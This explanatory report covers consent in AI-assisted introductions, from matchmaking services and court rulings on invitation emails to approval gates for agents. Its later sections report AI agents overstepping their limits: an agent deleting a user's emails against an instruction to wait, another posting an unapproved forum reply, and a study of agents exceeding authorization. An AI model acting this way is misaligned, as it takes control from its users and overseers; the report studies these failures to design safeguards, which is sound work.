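Stirlingshire wants to use Boardy to find experienced financial advisers who would join its platform. An adviser thinking of leaving another firm has the same secret as Bob. If Stirlingshire learned his name before he had agreed to anything, his employer might hear of it even if no introduction followed.

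Boardy reports more than 336,768 introductions and conversations with over 286,000 people. Its homepage quotes satisfied users, including one who had 11 calls and closed two deals in a week. These counts and testimonials are not evidence that the consent step works. Judging that would require knowing how many people Boardy asked, how many declined, and what they knew when they answered.

The homepage also has a ready-made prompt for ChatGPT or Claude to open a Boardy link and follow the instructions there. Alice's assistant could therefore deal with Boardy on her behalf. If the assistant could also accept an introduction for her, Boardy would need a way to distinguish an acceptance written by a language model from Alice's own reply.

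### Contact details are not identity

Anyone who knows Bob's name, such as a recruiter who has seen his profile, can usually reach him without the service's help. IBTimes UK's *Singles Are Turning LinkedIn Profiles Into Background Checks* retells a case from *The Wall Street Journal* in which Sam Sawchuck saw Rachel Wong on Tinder and then sent her a connection request on LinkedIn. She was happy to hear from him in the end, but all he had needed from Tinder was to see her profile.

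Withholding contact details is still useful because it stops a service from handing out private phone numbers and keeps casual requests out of people's inboxes. For someone like Wilson, this is most of what matters, because founders already know who he is and too many of them write to him. Bob, by contrast, would not mind one email from Carol, but he needs his job search to stay secret.

Virtual Intros, a networking app for conferences and other gatherings, also promises to withhold identity. According to the promotional announcement *BEYA Partners With Billionaire David Steward*, users find each other by interests and proximity, and the app reveals names, photos, employers and social media handles only when both have opted in. Companies also stay anonymous until then. This policy is closer to the naming rule than anything Jack & Jill or Boardy describes.

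Proximity could undo much of that protection. Users can set how close others must be to be discovered, from a few feet to anywhere in the world. If Carol sets it to a few feet and four people are standing near her, any match must be one of those four, and she can read their name badges. Even with a wider range, she could walk to another part of the hall and see whether the match disappears. How well this works depends on how quickly the app updates and whether it hides matches when too few people are nearby.

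The table compares the four services. "Not promised" means that the commitment described above does not extend to that point.

| Service | When the profile is released | When the name is released | When contact details are released | Whose yes is required | Who learns of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack & Jill | Before the recruiter asks for an introduction | No rule given; possibly with the profile | After both agree | The recruiter's, by making the request; then the candidate's | The recruiter, by email and in an archive |
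| daily.dev | After the developer opts in | No separate rule; possibly with the profile | In the introduction email at the latest | The developer's, then the recruiter's | Not stated |
| Boardy | Not promised | In the introduction at the latest | In the introduction at the latest | Both people's | Not promised |
| Virtual Intros | Interests and aims before either agrees | After both agree | Social media handles after both agree | Both people's | Not promised |

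None of these services has someone like Alice, who knows both people and can stop a bad match. Their introductions need two approvals, compared with five for Alice's. This makes the services faster, but each candidate's decision matters more because nobody else will notice a problem like Carol's business partner.

### People who are listed without signing up

Everyone discussed so far has joined a service, but other companies sell software that helps a user find out who could introduce them to a particular person, who may have no account. Draftboard's *Privacy policy* states that the people its customers research "can't see that they've been added, viewed, or researched". Everyone in the customer's organisation can see all the connections the software has found unless an administrator restricts access. Bob would not know that he was on anyone's list, so he could not object. The law partly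 determines whether a company may then write to him.

Happenstance, the company behind Feng's guide, also searches its users' contacts. A user's public profile names some of the people they know, unless they turn this off. If Alice has an account and hasn't turned this off, Carol can look through Alice's profile for engineers who fit "an engineer I used to work with", and could work out who Alice means even from a careful description. The test of a description therefore has to include what Alice's own accounts reveal about her contacts.

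At Boomerang, a human "Super Connector" receives an email about each new request, evaluates it and sends the introduction, according to the company's *Reviewing requests and making introductions*. *Requesting an introduction* explains that Boomerang's AI agent, Rudy, turns the requester's notes into a briefing and drafts of the introduction. The connector's decision is user approval, like Alice's, so the connector still has to ask the other person for consent.

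### Complaints and independent checks

No one seems to have published an independent test of whether any of these services keeps to the order it describes, and no regulator seems to have made a finding on it. The lack of findings is weak evidence that they do, because a candidate whose name leaked early might never find out how it happened.

The press did report a complaint about Boardy, but it concerned marketing. On the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Boardy sent unsolicited, Trump-themed emails that commented on some women's looks. BetaKit's *Your "mouth commands attention"* quotes the message to Milly Barker, which also said that her eyes sparkled. Men typically received compliments on professional qualities such as "approachable excellence", according to the technology news site DIGIT. Boardy's chief executive apologised. The episode shows that a promise to get both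 people's agreement before an introduction does not restrict the company's own messages, which a matchmaking company can send to everyone in its database. It is not evidence of whether Boardy gets that agreement.

An outsider could test the order in which a service discloses information without access to its code. Two volunteers would join the same service, one as a recruiter and one as a candidate, and save every screen and message they received. The candidate would agree in some trials and decline in others. Comparing their records would show what the recruiter knew before the candidate answered, and whether a refusal looked different from silence to the recruiter. It would be hard to get the software to match the two volunteers with each other, except on a service like Jack & Jill, where the recruiter can pick a candidate directly once the profile appears.

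## Invitation emails in court, and how far one consent reaches

Long before AI assistants, social networks offered to email a member's contacts in her name and invite them to join. The member first let the company read her address book. Courts and regulators have since had to decide which of those emails she had agreed to, and whether her consent had any legal force for the people who received them.

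### One click and three emails

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, called its version Add Connections. Nine members sued over it in a federal court in California. In *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, the judge, Koh (2014), described the screens a new member clicked through. One asked for the member's email address and promised that LinkedIn would not "email anyone without your permission". If the member used Gmail, a Google page then let her allow or refuse access to her contacts. If she allowed it, LinkedIn listed the contacts who were already members and then, under the heading "Why not invite some people?", those who were not.

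LinkedIn had ticked everyone on both lists in advance. A screenshot in the case shows 1,132 people selected for an invitation, with only the first ten visible without scrolling. The member could untick people, skip the step or click "Add to Network".

That click sent each selected person an email, signed with the member's name, saying that she would like to add him to her professional network. If he had not joined, LinkedIn sent the message again after one week and a third time after two. One click could therefore produce up to 3 × 1,132 = 3,396 emails. The members alleged that they could stop the reminders only by opening and withdrawing each invitation separately.

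The plaintiffs argued that LinkedIn had used their names to promote itself without their consent, which California law forbids. Koh treated the first email and the reminders differently. She found that a reasonable user would have understood that LinkedIn was about to send an invitation in the user's name. The page invited the user to do that and stated how many people the user had selected. LinkedIn had also given the user three chances to leave the process.

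However, the screens did not mention reminders. Koh found it plausible that a reasonable user would think she had authorised one invitation, and that any further email would need further permission. The promise on the earlier screen "may have actively led users astray".

LinkedIn replied that the reminders did no extra harm because they were identical to the first email. Koh did not accept this. The first reminder goes only to people who have ignored the invitation, and the second only to people who have ignored both earlier emails. These recipients may conclude that the member spams her contacts or can't take a hint, so the same words can do more harm each time.

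Koh was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so she ruled only that the claim about the reminders was plausible enough to continue. She dismissed the federal claims about collecting the addresses, because members had clicked "Allow". The claim about the reminders also survived a second attempt at dismissal, in *Perkins v. LinkedIn Corp* (2014), though Courthouse News reports that Koh threw out a request for $750 for each member. The parties then settled, so no trial established whether the members had agreed to the reminders. Koh (2015) gave the settlement preliminary approval that September, in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*.

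In *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California defined the settlement class as members whose names had appeared in emails sent through Add Connections between September 2011 and October 2014. The settlement therefore covered the senders but not the recipients.

### Approving a sequence of messages

Alice's assistant could easily repeat LinkedIn's mistake. Suppose Alice approves the consent request to Bob and he does not reply. Five days later, the assistant sends him a reminder in her name without showing it to her. Bob thinks Alice is pushing him, but she doesn't know about the reminder.

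The assistant could ask Alice to approve the reminder when it falls due. Or it could show her both messages at the start, with the date of the second and the condition that it goes out only if Bob has not answered. Koh's reasoning suggests that this would be enough, since the problem with LinkedIn's screens was that they didn't mention the later emails. It would also spare Alice an interruption. But she may run into Bob in the meantime and find that he is tired of job offers, so she needs a single button that cancels everything still waiting to go out.

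Reminders are only one of the messages that can follow an approved one.

| Later message | The yes already given | Why that yes may not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to Bob | Alice's approval of the consent request | She approved one email, and a second puts pressure on someone who has not replied. |
| Answer to Bob's question about the salary | Alice's approval of the consent request | The answer may disclose something about Carol's company that Carol has not agreed to share. |
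| Calendar invitation that includes Carol's business partner | Bob's consent to be identified to Carol | He agreed to be identified to her, not to her partner. |
| Email a month later asking how the meeting went | All the approvals for the introduction | Nobody agreed to hear from the assistant after the joint message. |

The third of these would harm Bob the most, because the partner is married to his manager. It is also easy to miss, because by then the introduction has succeeded and a developer may assume that no more approvals are needed.

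### The people who never clicked anything

In Germany, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Facebook on behalf of the public over a similar feature. Friend Finder, which Facebook introduced in 2010, imported a member's address book and sent invitations to people who had not joined. On 14 January 2016 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, upheld a Berlin ruling against Facebook, as vzbv's *Landmark Judgment of the German Federal Court of Justice (BGH)* (2016) reports.

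The law firm Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice* (2016) reports that the court held the invitations to be harassing advertising and found that Facebook had misled its members about how it would use their contacts. According to vzbv's (2014) summary of the earlier Berlin judgment, it didn't matter that the member appeared as the sender, because the emails came from a recommendation function that Facebook had provided to send them. Facebook had also misled members by not properly telling them that Friend Finder would write to friends and relatives outside Facebook as well as look for those already on it.

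By the time of the ruling, Facebook had changed the feature to let new users choose who received an invitation, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *"Are your friends already on Facebook?" violates competition law*. This gave new users more control but did not give recipients any.

Belgium's regulator assessed the same practice under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 25/2020* (2020) does not name the company, but MLex's *Match Group's Twoo fined in Belgium for GDPR breach* identified it as Twoo, a social network for meeting new people. Twoo had 4.5 million monthly active users, 1.5 million of them in the EU. A member could import her address book from a mail provider, and Twoo stored every address in it. Until July 2019, Twoo also preselected all of them to receive an invitation.

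Twoo argued that the member's consent was enough because the invitation was a personal message from her and the details in her address book were primarily hers. The authority rejected this because only the person whose data a company uses can consent to that use, except where a parent consents for a child or someone has a legal mandate. Alice's consent therefore cannot replace Bob's, either in law or in etiquette.

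The authority then considered whether Twoo could have used the contacts' data without consent. The GDPR lets a company use personal data if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data for that interest, and does not override the rights of the person concerned. The authority accepted that Twoo had a legitimate interest in helping members find people they knew. But Twoo needed only to check which contacts were already members and delete the rest at once, a procedure the authority calls "compare and forget". Instead, it could keep non-members' details until three months after the member closed her account, and it set no clear limit on what kinds of detail it imported. The authority therefore found that Twoo had gone beyond what it needed and, largely for the same reasons, had overridden the contacts' rights.

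The authority fined Twoo €50,000, which it said was 0.5 per cent of annual turnover. Twoo had already stopped sending the invitations in February 2020, and its owner told MLex that it strongly disagreed with the decision. The ruling carries somewhat more weight than one regulator's opinion, because the authority had to send its draft to the regulators in the other countries concerned. The Dutch regulator objected to the first draft and asked for a fuller analysis of legitimate interest, but none of the regulators objected to the revised draft.

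American and European law also differed on the ticked boxes. Koh thought that a member who saw "1132 Selected" and clicked anyway had agreed to the first email. The Belgian authority held that ticking recipients in advance invalidated even the member's own consent. It relied on *Planet49*, a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found that leaving a preselected tick in place is not active behaviour. If an assistant opens its approval screen with Bob and six other engineers already selected, the user's approval would be hard to defend as valid consent in Europe.

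### Asking for permission to ask

One sentence in the Belgian decision seems to rule out consent requests altogether. The authority believes that the GDPR does not allow a company to email third parties to obtain their consent. If this applied to Alice's assistant, it would need Bob's consent before it could ask him for consent.

Three lawyers writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that this puts a platform in a "near-impossible situation". The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in a summary of their article that the decision makes most tell-a-friend systems impracticable. The criticism has some merit, since these systems are mainly used to reach people who have not joined.

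In its decision, the Belgian Data Protection Authority noted that members remained free to invite people through channels they already used, such as ordinary email. It objected to Twoo storing non-members' addresses and writing to them from its own system. It conceded that there had been room for debate about how far legitimate interest could justify such invitations, but it considered it clear that a member could not consent on a non-member's behalf.

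This is a reason to send the consent request from Alice's own mailbox to an address Bob gave her. A matchmaking company that collects Bob's details from Alice's contacts and writes to him itself is in much the same position as Twoo. A company that writes only to people who have signed up is in a stronger position, because the authority allowed Twoo to send emails between existing members once the boxes were no longer ticked in advance.

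German courts have made a distinction that suits introductions better. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VI ZR 134/15* (2015), a man had asked his insurer by email to confirm that he had cancelled a contract. An automatic reply confirmed receipt of his email and advertised free storm warnings by text message and a weather app. He wrote back that he did not want advertising and received the same automatic reply, then received it again when he sent another email eight days later.

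The court treated a private person's mailbox as part of his private sphere. It explained that merely contacting someone normally infringes his rights only if he has clearly said he does not want contact, because a stricter rule would seriously restrict people's freedom to communicate. The man had clearly objected before the third reply, so he won. The insurer had to stop, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each further breach.

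The court accepted the confirmation itself, which it did not regard as advertising, but found that this did not justify the rest of the email. It acknowledged that a couple of extra lines are a small nuisance. But automated email is cheap and quick, so it reasoned that many senders would start adding such lines if they were lawful. An AI assistant can write individual emails almost as cheaply, which strengthens this concern.

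The ruling doesn't settle whether a consent request is lawful, because the man had written to the insurer first, whereas Bob has not written to Alice about a job. It does suggest that a request should contain no advertising, which the Bundesgerichtshof defines broadly as any statement made in the course of business to promote goods or services, including free extras that promote sales indirectly. German competition law requires the recipient's express consent before anyone sends advertising by email. A line at the bottom of Alice's message inviting Bob to try the assistant himself would very probably count as advertising.

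The purpose of the introduction matters too. A private note asking whether Bob wants to talk about a job looks less like advertising than one asking whether he wants to see Carol's product. If Carol were looking for customers, the request could itself be advertising, even if it named no one.

The assistant also has to remember objections. If Bob answers "please don't send me these", he has refused all such requests, not just the introduction to Carol. The assistant should record this and check it before sending him any later request, including one on behalf of somebody else. Otherwise it will write to him again in the autumn about Dan's company, against his stated wishes.

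### What counts as a yes under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company may be able to use personal data without consent by relying on a legitimate interest or on a contract with the person. A double opt-in is not in itself a legal requirement. But if the company relies on consent, the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it before the company uses the data, through a statement or some other clear action. Silence is not enough, which fits the rule that Bob's failure to reply by the deadline counts as a no.

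Bob's consent would hardly be free if Alice were his manager and he feared disappointing her. "Specific" limits his consent to the purpose and the people he was told about. If he agrees to be identified to a founder for a conversation about a job, that consent does not allow Carol's company to add him to its marketing list. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Belgian DPA fines data broker* (2025) describes the case of a man who received advertising by post from a company he had never dealt with. A telecom operator had passed his details to the data broker Infobel, which had passed them to a media agency. The authority fined Infobel €40,000 for reselling them without his valid consent, and ordered it to inform its corporate customers of the decision.

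If the introduction names neither person at first, Bob's consent is arguably not fully informed, because he has read only a description of Carol. Naming her to him before he consents, with her permission, would give the company running the assistant a safer basis.

Under Article 7 of the regulation, whoever relies on consent must also be able to prove it. The company therefore has to keep both the source record and the request Bob was answering, which shows what he agreed to. It will need them if he complains. The consent record makes the two easy to find, and its fields can be modelled on those of a payment approval.

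Article 7 also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Bob agreed by replying to an email, so another short reply should be enough to withdraw. He should not have to create an account or find a settings page. The software therefore has to check for new messages from him immediately before it sends the joint message, since he may have withdrawn ten minutes earlier. If he withdraws after the joint message, the company can still stop using his details.

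A refusal also binds the company. Under European guidance that the Belgian Data Protection Authority quotes, a company that asks for consent may not switch to legitimate interest when there is a problem with the consent. If Bob says no, the company can't use Carol's good business reason for meeting him to justify identifying him to her. Asking people and then ignoring their answer would be worse than not asking, because they would think they had a choice.

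### When a favour falls outside the law

Many of Alice's introductions may not come under the GDPR. The regulation does not apply to a private person's purely personal or household activities. Its preamble gives correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples, provided they have no connection with a professional or commercial activity. If Alice introduces two friends who both play chess, she is clearly outside the regulation.

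Introducing Bob to Carol is harder to classify. Alice is doing a favour for two people she knows and gets nothing for it, but Carol is hiring for her company. If Alice had invested in that company, or if a recruitment firm paid her for each introduction, she could hardly call it purely personal. Wilson, who introduced people several times a day as a venture capitalist, would also have struggled to call his introductions purely personal.

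Alice's exemption does not cover the company behind the assistant. Under its preamble, the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for other people's personal activities. The Belgian authority applied this to Twoo, so the GDPR could apply to the company even when the member who sent the same invitation is exempt.

Twoo was fully responsible because it made the important decisions. It decided why to store the addresses and how long to keep them, and it largely chose the recipients by ticking them in advance. The maker of an assistant that searches Alice's contacts, suggests Bob and keeps a profile of him for future matches would have a similar role. If the assistant instead sent a message Alice had approved to a person she had named, she would make more of the decisions and its maker would look more like a mail provider. Even a company that only handles data on someone else's instructions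 can have duties under the GDPR.

Under an older opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, which Twoo cited in its defence, an invitation counted as a personal message if nobody put pressure on the sender or the recipient, the company did not choose the recipient, the email clearly showed who had sent it, and the sender knew its full content. The Belgian Data Protection Authority thought these conditions too lenient for invitations to non-members but still used them for emails between members.

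An assistant can meet most of them if Alice approves the exact text and the message goes out under her name. The choice of recipient is harder, because finding a good match is part of what she wants the assistant to do. It could show her several candidates, with none preselected, and let her pick. But if she always takes the first name on the list, the software is in effect choosing for her.

### Telling Bob that he is dealing with an AI

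The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide AI systems to design those that interact directly with people so that these people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An assistant that writes to Bob and answers his questions by itself would fall under this rule. An email that the assistant drafted and Alice approved is a less clear case. A sentence saying that Alice uses an AI assistant for introductions would remove the doubt and tell Bob that software will read his reply. He might then leave out the part about his manager, or ask Alice to phone him.

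The Act also classes AI systems used to recruit or select people as high-risk. The duties do not apply yet, but they will include keeping logs and allowing human oversight. A service that evaluates candidates for recruiters, as Jack & Jill's agents do, would probably have to comply. Alice's assistant probably would not have to if it only passes on her own suggestion of a friend, but the duties are more likely to cover it if Carol sends a job description and the assistant ranks Alice's former colleagues against it.

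## An inbox deleted despite an instruction to wait, and how software enforces the wait

Consent rules work only if the assistant waits for an answer. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her agent to wait, and for weeks it did. But in February 2026 it deleted real emails when she had asked only for suggestions.

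### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage its user's email and calendar. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

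Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference in Barcelona that it had deleted the entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists the case as an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

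According to Yue, the agent lost her original instruction during compaction, in which the agent's software condenses the earlier text of a long session and continues with the shorter version. This happens when the session fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. If the shorter version omits a rule, the model no longer has it. Yue wrote that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction".

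She was not certain that this fully explained the incident. Beforehand, she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she wrote afterwards that she might have missed one. In that case, the model could have had instructions both to be proactive and to wait, and followed the wrong one.

The agent's own account doesn't establish whether Yue's explanation is right. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the agent as telling her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That seems to contradict her explanation, but she had just asked whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval, which put the instruction back into the model's context. A model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is also newly generated text and may be wrong.

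The agent then told her that it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule, and that the mistake would not happen again. The saved rule may last longer than a sentence in a conversation, but it is still text that the model reads and can fail to follow.

Yue had tested the routine for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox", and she said this made her overconfident. If her explanation is right, the test could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox never filled the context window. Alice could make the same mistake by trying her assistant on two short email threads and then giving it ten years of mail.

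### A forum reply that its user had not approved

Futurism, relaying reporting by The Information and The Verge, describes an incident at Meta a month later. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that an employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could then see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* gives the same account, also from The Information. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level and said that nobody had misused any user data.

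The agent published a reply that its user had not approved. In a separate failure, an employee then acted on the reply's bad advice without checking it. Meta's spokesperson spoke mainly about the employee, saying that a footer identified the reply as automated and that further checks would have prevented the exposure. The spokesperson also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response".

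An approval gate on the posting tool would have stopped the first failure. It might not have prevented the second, because the engineer could have read the answer, found it plausible and approved it. The data exposure is therefore poor evidence of the harm a missing gate causes. The unapproved post is the relevant part for introductions, where a response alone can do all the harm. If Alice asks her assistant what it thinks of Bob for Carol's job and the assistant sends its answer to Carol, Carol learns about Bob even though the assistant has changed no settings and deleted nothing.

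Futurism does not report whether the engineer had told the agent to wait, but either way the software let it post.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their users have not authorised. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and turned each into a test task. They created another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

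Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions the user has not authorised. A run counts as exceeding authority if the agent takes any action on that list, even if the action does no harm. In one task, the user lets the agent diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it exceeds its authority by also posting sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

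They ran all 286 tasks with four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The lowest rate for any combination of model, effort and harness was 10.5 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6 per cent, for GLM 5.3 at high effort. Both were in OpenAI's harness.

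| Comparison | Share of runs that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task / ordinary pressures | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Unauthorised action directly harmful / not directly harmful | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing / did not ask | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance, but the difference between planted instructions and ordinary pressures probably isn't. This second difference suggests that an assistant can go wrong without an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95 per cent of the tasks, and across the 24 combinations the completion rate had no relation to how often agents overstepped.

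Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from situations in which agents had already failed, so the figure of 19.2 per cent does not mean that one in five everyday jobs goes wrong. But they counted only the actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97. Each run had a five-minute limit, so the study probably has little bearing on long sessions like Yue's.

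Telling agents to ask first might help less than the last comparison in the table suggests, because agents that were going to stay within bounds anyway may also have been more inclined to ask. The user in these tests was a program that answered whenever the agent contacted it and refused anything outside the authorisation. Even so, agents that asked overstepped in 14 per cent of runs. In 68 per cent of runs, the agent never asked before finishing.

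### An instruction and a gate

The study's test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so it measured how well instructions work on their own. An instruction works only if the model still has it in its context, recognises that it applies and does not make the forbidden tool call. If the model makes the call anyway, nothing else prevents the action.

With a gate, the email software holds the joint message until the required approvals are recorded, even if the model has lost all of its instructions.

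| What happens | With an instruction only | With a gate in the email software |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction removes the rule | The model may send the message | The software holds the message |
| Another instruction tells the model to be proactive | The model may follow either one | The software holds the message |
| Alice changes her mind while the assistant is working | She has to get the model to respond in time | She cancels the held message |
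| A stranger's email claims that Bob has agreed | The model may believe it | The software holds the message until it finds Bob's own reply |
| The model reaches the mailbox through another program | The model may send the message | The gate has no effect |
| Alice approves without reading | The message goes out | The message goes out if Bob and Carol have agreed |

Yue had to reach another machine to stop an agent that was already deleting her email. With a gate on deletion, the agent would have had to wait for her approval first, and she could have responded whenever she next looked at her phone.

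This holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the mailbox. Yue had given hers control of a computer, according to Futurism, and an agent like that might open the mail program or a web browser even if its own email tool required approval. The safest arrangement is to give the mailbox password to a small separate program, which checks the approvals and sends the messages, and to let the agent only pass drafts to it. The agent must also be unable to write to the approval records, or it could approve its own messages.

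Instructions are still useful because a gate can block bad messages but doesn't improve what the model proposes. If the model keeps proposing messages that nobody wants, Alice will have to reject them all. She may then start approving messages without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. The instruction should make bad proposals rare, and the gate should stop the ones that still occur.

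### How software pauses and resumes

A gate is easy to build if Alice is at the screen, because the program can wait for her click. Bob and Carol may take days to respond, and developers can't count on a program running uninterrupted for that long, so the software has to save the task and resume it later.

1. **Save the state.** The software writes the pending call to a database, with the recipients, the exact text, the approvals still missing and the deadline.
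2. **Stop.** The program ends or turns to other work. Nothing needs to keep running for this introduction.
3. **Receive the decision.** Alice presses a button, or an email arrives from Bob. The software works out which introduction the answer belongs to, usually from the email thread, and records it.
4. **Check.** The software reads the saved entry again and tests whether every required yes is there and still valid.
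5. **Continue.** If so, the software carries out the saved call and gives the model the result. If not, it goes back to waiting.

In the last step, the software should send the saved text. If the model wrote the message again, the new version might contain something Alice never saw.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its servers, distinguishes kinds of approval partly by how long they take. A tool that needs one more detail from the user typically gets it within minutes. For longer waits, such as waiting for Carol to answer a consent request, Cloudflare offers "workflows", which can stay paused for months or more without keeping an agent running.

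Software can resume a paused task in more than one way. OpenAI's tools for building agents, described in the first section, return a saved state of the whole task, and the application later continues from it. Cloudflare's system for code written by a model reruns the code from the beginning. When the code reaches a call it has already completed, the system supplies the result from a log instead of repeating the call. It then carries out the newly approved call and continues.

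Suppose the code sends consent requests to Bob and Carol, then tries to send the joint message. That message needs approval, so the code stops. When the approval arrives, the code starts again from the top. It finds both consent requests and their results in the log, so it skips them and sends the joint message. Replaying the code is safe as long as the log is complete. If Carol's request had been sent but not logged, she would receive it again.

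Cloudflare's sample programs show the mechanism well, but they deal with company expenses, so a developer would have to change several things to use them for introductions. In one of them, the software sends a reminder after four hours and refers the request to a manager after a day. Carol has no manager who can consent on her behalf, so if she doesn't answer in time, the software can only treat the request as refused.

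Another sample handles decisions that need several approvers. It ignores repeat approvals from the same person and goes ahead once it has enough. For an introduction, the software has to keep a separate entry for each person who must approve. The joint message needs approval from Alice, Bob and Carol, but if the software only counted to three, it would also send the message after Alice, her business partner and Bob said yes, without Carol's agreement.

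The sample approval screen also records every approval under the fixed name "admin", whoever presses the button. That is harmless in a demonstration, but in a real product Alice could not prove who had approved what. The sample log has columns for the decision, person, time and reason, but none for the approved text. A log of introductions needs that text too, because Alice's approval applies to one exact message.

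### Carol answers on day nine

Suppose Alice's assistant sends both consent requests on the same day and gives Bob and Carol ten days to reply. The server that runs the assistant restarts on day five to install an update.

| Day | What happens | What the joint message is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice approves both consent requests and the software sends them | Bob, Carol and Alice |
| 2 | Bob agrees | Carol and Alice |
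| 5 | The server restarts | Carol and Alice |
| 9, morning | Carol agrees | Alice |
| 9, afternoon | Alice reads the joint message and approves it | Nothing, so the software makes its final checks and sends it |

The restart makes no difference because the database is on disk. If the developer had kept the state only in the program's memory, the restart would have erased it, and Carol's yes would have reached a program with no record of asking her. Letting the model work out the state from the mailbox would bring back the danger that the gate was meant to remove, because the model could mistake a friendly email from Bob about something else for his consent.

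Carol might also reply while the server is down. Her email would wait in the mailbox, but the software might never get the notification that it had arrived. So after every restart, the software should look through all the mail that has come in since it last checked.

The deadline can cause trouble even if the server never restarts. Cloudflare's sample times out after seven days. If the developer leaves that number unchanged but the email gives Carol ten days to reply, nothing happens when she agrees on day nine, even though she met Alice's deadline. The software should take both the date in the email and its own timeout from the same database entry.

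If the email had said seven days, Carol would really be late. By then Bob would have received the closing note, so the assistant could not just continue. It should show Carol's answer to Alice. If Alice still likes the idea, the assistant can ask Bob again, in the same words as before.

The update on day five could break replay, which assumes that the code is unchanged. Suppose the new version asks Carol first and Bob second. If the log identifies calls only by their position, the result of Bob's request will be where the new code looks for Carol's. To avoid this, the developer can finish open introductions with the old version, or the software can store plain facts, such as "Bob: agreed on day 2", which any later version can read whatever order it works in.

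### How the same email goes out twice

Even with a well-kept log, the software can send a message twice, because sending an email and recording that it was sent are separate steps. On day nine, the software passes the joint message to the mail service and then writes "sent" in its log. The server might crash at any point, and if it crashes between those steps, the software could restart with no record that the message was sent and send it again.

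| When the server crashes | Has the message gone out? | What the log shows | What the software does after restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mail service receives the message | No | Not sent | Sends it, correctly |
| After the mail service accepts it but before the software updates the log | Yes | Not sent | Sends it a second time |
| After the software updates the log | Yes | Sent | Nothing, correctly |

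The log is the same in the first two cases, so the software can't use it to determine whether to try again. Writing "sent" in the log before sending the message would prevent the duplicate, but a crash between the two steps would leave the log listing a message that was never sent.

A crash is one of several causes. The mail service may accept the message but its confirmation may get lost on the network, so the software sends the message again. Alice may tap "approve" twice on a slow phone. Two copies of the program, running on different servers, may both detect Carol's reply.

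Sending the joint message twice would only look careless. Sending Bob a second consent request would be worse, because he would take it for a reminder and could not know that a technical fault had caused it.

The usual remedy is to give each message a unique key, which programmers call an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The software creates the key when it first saves the message and sends it to the mail service with every attempt. A key might look like this:

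introduction-417 / joint-message

The mail service keeps a list of the keys it has accepted. When it receives a new key, it sends the message and stores the result. For a key already on the list, it returns the stored result without sending anything. After the crash in the second row of the table, the software would try again with the same key, get back the stored result showing that the message had already gone out, and correct its log.

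The key has to stay the same for every attempt to send a message. If the software generated a new random key each time, the mail service would treat the second attempt as a new message. It is also better to base the key on the message's role than on its wording. If Alice corrects a typo after the first attempt went through, a key made from the text would change, and Bob and Carol would get both versions. A reminder has a different role and needs its own key, or the mail service would block it as a duplicate of the first request.

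Not every mail service accepts such keys. An assistant that sends from Alice's ordinary mailbox can put the key in the message's identification line, a hidden field in every email, and search her sent folder for it before trying again. This is less reliable because a sent message may take a moment to appear in the folder. If the software still can't tell whether the email was sent, it should ask Alice to check.

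The software can also use the key to keep a double tap or a duplicate program from sending the message twice. Before sending, a program has to claim the key in the database, which allows only one claim. Any other program finds the key taken and stops. If the program that claimed the key crashes, the software has to check whether the message went out before trying again.

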